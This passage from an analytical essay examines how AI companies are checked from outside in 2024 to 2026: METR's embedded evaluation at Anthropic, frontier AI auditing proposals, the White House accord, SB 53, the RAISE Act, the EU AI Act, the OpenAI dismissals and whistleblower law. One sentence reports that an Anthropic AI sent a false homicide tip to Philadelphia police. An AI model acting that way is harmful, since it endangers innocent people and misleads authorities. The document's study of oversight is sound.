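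Barkett and colleagues would add two requirements. First, managers would have to answer safety objections in writing, and the objections would also go to someone who doesn't report to the people who want to ship the product. Second, a company would need positive evidence of safety before moving to each new stage of a release, and the power to halt would be held separately. If the first requirement had applied in May, the team that saw the message board would have been entitled to a reply.

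Kroll and colleagues treat safety as work that an organisation can never finish. They criticise companies for adopting "risk-reduction rituals" without checking that these make anyone safer. They suggest changes to both structure and culture, including senior posts for safety staff, careful study of near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who persistently look for what is wrong. A company can create the posts in a week, but it takes longer to convince staff that a curmudgeon's career will not suffer, and staff will judge that mainly by what happens to the first few curmudgeons.

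OpenAI has had trouble keeping its safety leaders. Jan Leike's Superalignment team dissolved in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo describes as Superalignment's apparent successor, and made its leader, Josh Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam later resigned, and within days Johannes Heidecke, who led other safety teams, was leaving too. Gizmodo says its timeline may lack some details, and people leave jobs for many reasons. Still, each departure removes someone who knows which warnings the company has missed before, and the successor has to learn this from written procedures.

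## Auditors, evaluators and employee protection, 2024 to 2026: placing the check outside management

Some people who left AI companies over safety, and some who stayed, have asked for outside checks on their employers. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to tolerate open criticism instead of forbidding it, and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who went public after those channels failed. The signatories argued that whistleblower law was little help because it mainly covers illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct.

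One of them was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his OpenAI shares to speak. Few people could doubt his commitment, yet he asked for structural reform so that others would need less courage to do the same.

In July 2026 a second employee letter, "Pacing the Frontier", addressed the speed of development. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay with almost the same title, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates that essay's plan in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

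Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI promised to match it. The other two steps need governments. A chief executive's call for restraint is some evidence of ethical commitment, but outsiders can learn more from the terms he sets for outside assessment: who appoints and pays the assessors, and what they may see, publish and stop.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has nearly the same access to a company's systems and staff as an employee. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR, the non-profit that had studied the Hugging Face breach, had started work as its embedded evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment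 teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

METR had wanted something like this for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its earlier work with AI companies as informal pilots and asks for formal arrangements and commitments on access.

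METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can insist on narrowly defined cuts, but METR may publicly dispute a cut without revealing the information removed. These terms seem to have taken some bargaining, as Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The fear has some basis, since an evaluator with deep access is also a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

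The need for access threatens evaluators' independence more than money does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a rule that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could survive losing Anthropic as a partner. But METR needs to see models and records that only the companies can provide, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic chose METR and has no legal obligation to keep it on. Anthropic also has not announced any power for METR to delay a training run or a release.

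Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier of evaluators who see more than SecureBio and can publish without approval, so "independent evaluation" can involve different levels of access and different publication rights within one company. OpenAI was further behind, saying on 9 October that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

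METR, like the National Transportation Safety Board, can publish but not give orders, and it has neither the Board's legal right to investigate nor its right to receive a written reply.

### From evaluation to audit

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a broader approach called frontier AI auditing. Auditors would check whether a company's safety claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only in-house and how it makes safety decisions. They could interview staff and ask for training records, governance documents and figures on how the company divides its computing power.

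Such an audit could have shown how much computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team actually received. It would also have covered the in-house test runs behind the Hugging Face breach.

The proposal grades audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the first, which Brundage and colleagues considered the best existing practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access and less trust in the company's statements, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. Audits available today are therefore more reliable at finding honest mistakes than at detecting deliberate deception.

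The proposal would standardise auditors' contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, require auditors to disclose financial ties, and impose a waiting period on people who move between companies and audit firms. It treats alternatives to payment by the audited company as urgent but does not settle on one. The trial in Gujarat, in which factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, suggests that changing who pays should come early. Anthropic still picks its own evaluators, though it seems to agree with the change in principle. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company's June 2026 policy framework included a system to rate evaluators and assign them to developers.

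Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved the misleading accounts of Enron, an energy company that paid Andersen more for consulting than for auditing. The board inspects audit firms and can bar them from auditing listed companies. These companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors, rather than managers, now choose the audit firm. AI could adopt a similar compromise, which would leave the conflict of interest in place but have a body with legal powers check the auditors.

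### The accord and the planned standards body

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They pledged to strengthen their internal controls and work with outside auditors or evaluators. Trump called the commitment "morally binding" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). It is not legally binding, so it does not legally prevent a company from hiring a lenient auditor, or none.

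The government has kept some of its authority. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, Trump's Super Intelligence Force declared that companies had to report security incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). It is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

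Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had not announced a launch by early December. The companies had originally sought federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

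The planners' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. But the law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. If the AI companies copy FINRA without federal oversight, a member that dislikes a ruling can leave. The nuclear industry's peer inspections were also voluntary, but the utilities knew that a federal regulator could close their plants.

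李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, reports that the proposed body would write rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its organisers had not decided whether it would test models itself. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, although the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list.

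Barnes and Christiano are obvious people to ask, but both could have conflicts of interest. If Barnes accepted, she could be advising on standards for her own organisation's work, and Christiano would be advising a body that sets standards for OpenAI. Few people understand the technology well enough to judge it, and many of them already have ties to the companies or the auditors.

### Laws in force and laws to come

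California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a frontier safety policy, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law goes beyond pure self-certification because a company that ignores its own policy can be taken to court. But the company still writes the policy and can loosen it if it publishes its reasons, and the law does not require an outside audit.

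New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois has gone further and passed a law that requires audits. How much protection the audits add will depend on who picks the auditors and who checks their work.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers are too new to have much of a record. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the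 market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission could have intervened in runs like those behind the July breach.

| Check | Who chooses the assessors | What they or officials can stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Nothing | Working since October, voluntary |
| White House accord | Each company | Nothing that a court would enforce | Signed, not legally binding |
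| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not settled | Not settled | Planned |
| California's SB 53 | No outside assessor required | No direct power over releases, but penalties for violations | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | No outside assessor required | No direct power over releases, but penalties for violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A model's availability in the EU | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |

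Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) sums up the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". That is a fair description of Congress, but California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach during those weeks.

Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and would have 72 hours to report any imminent danger of the kinds the bill lists. The department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation and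 incident reporting.

With such a high threshold, officials would have to show that a model is dangerous before they could stop it, even though the developer knows far more about it than they do.

On 30 November Amodei published a broader outline for legislation. He wants outside testing, with government authority to block unsafe models, and suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to build the next one. He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him as saying no incident had prompted the delay, and reports that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January. If that is accurate, the delay is better evidence of ethical commitment than the summer's pauses, most of which followed a breach.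 But Anthropic will again decide for itself whether it has made enough progress.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors learn much from employees, so it matters what happens to employees who talk to them. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

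All three had been outspoken. About three weeks earlier, Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. Korbak says the company cited the way he had communicated with METR, without giving him more details. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. In an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his view that the company dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

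OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In the statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, its research leaders said an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but they did not say what the breach was.

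Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company with valuable secrets must be able to dismiss people who leak them, and it may have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public. But OpenAI investigated the matter itself, and the dispute partly concerned contact with the people assessing the company. Whoever is right, employees who do not know what Korbak did wrong cannot know how to avoid doing it, so their safest course is to tell evaluators less.

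Clearer rules would help both sides. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and publish the limits on evaluators' access. A company could also state in advance what its employees may tell an evaluator, and let someone outside management decide disputed cases. NASA's reporting scheme for pilots worked because pilots knew exactly which reports the regulator could not use against them.

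### What whistleblower law would protect

SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve a broken law, which addresses the main complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

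The law is much narrower about who may receive the report. It covers the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and certain colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover METR or any other private evaluator, although the letter had asked for a channel to an independent organisation. If Korbak lost his job only because of what he told METR, SB 53 would probably not help him. It might help if he took the same concern to the attorney general and the danger was serious enough. An engineer without safety duties who came across a danger might get no protection under the Act even by reporting it to the attorney general.

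Other laws fill some of the gaps. US trade secret law gives people immunity if they confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about a suspected crime or other violation. US law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Since November this has covered Anthropic's staff, who could use it if the company misled investors about safety. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

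None of these laws lets an employee hand over documents simply because he thinks the public should see them. They mostly help after the employer has retaliated, when the employee has already lost income and access to the work. An anonymous channel to a regulator offers more protection because the company may never find out whom to punish, although in a small research team it may be easy to guess who made the report.

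### Can outsiders do the job?

Qualified assessors are very scarce. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

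A rough calculation supports him. In July Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 hacking tests for breaches. METR's six employees would need about ten working weeks to spend one minute on each test, so they have to rely on samples, software or the company's own summaries. This is an argument for having more evaluators and letting them choose the samples. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry also doubt whether the federal testing centre has enough expertise or money.

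Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. METR's staff are better placed than the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the FAA, because Anthropic does not set their pay or promotions. It does control their entry to the building. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos have experience of a similar problem as members of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, propose three conditions for effective oversight:

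- The overseers must be independent and represent different parts of the world. They must control their own membership, have funding that the company cannot take back, and be able to make some decisions that bind it.
- They must apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience.
- They must publish their decisions and explain how they reached them, and the company must respond in public.

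METR's arrangement partly meets the third condition. It does not meet the second if METR judges Anthropic by a safety policy that Anthropic can rewrite, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It also falls short of the first because METR, although it controls its own staff and has its own money, cannot bind Anthropic to anything.

The Oversight Board's record partly supports the proposal. The Board has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta, and by the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. But the binding decisions mostly concern individual posts, and a company can accept many of them with little effect on its business. Meta did not consult the Board before announcing in January 2025 that it would end fact-checking in the United States. An overseer of an AI company would be of limited use if it could bind the company on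 small questions but not on whether to train the next model.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, instead calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because only large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers of very large models that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, so most start-ups would not bear its direct costs. That weakens the objection, but it also leaves out smaller models, which can be dangerous too, particularly if anyone can download and modify them. Capture seems a greater risk at the planned standards authority, where three leading competitors would help decide which rivals need assessment and who is fit to assess them.

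Audits may also replace judgement. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and managers may treat a clean report as permission to stop worrying. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei assumes "operational excellence" and moderate caution can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level. If that assumption is wrong, auditors could truthfully report that a company had followed every procedure while it built something that no procedure could make safe. Assessors could guard against this by reporting what they were unable to test as well as what passed, but somebody would still have to be willing to stop the work because of that uncertainty.
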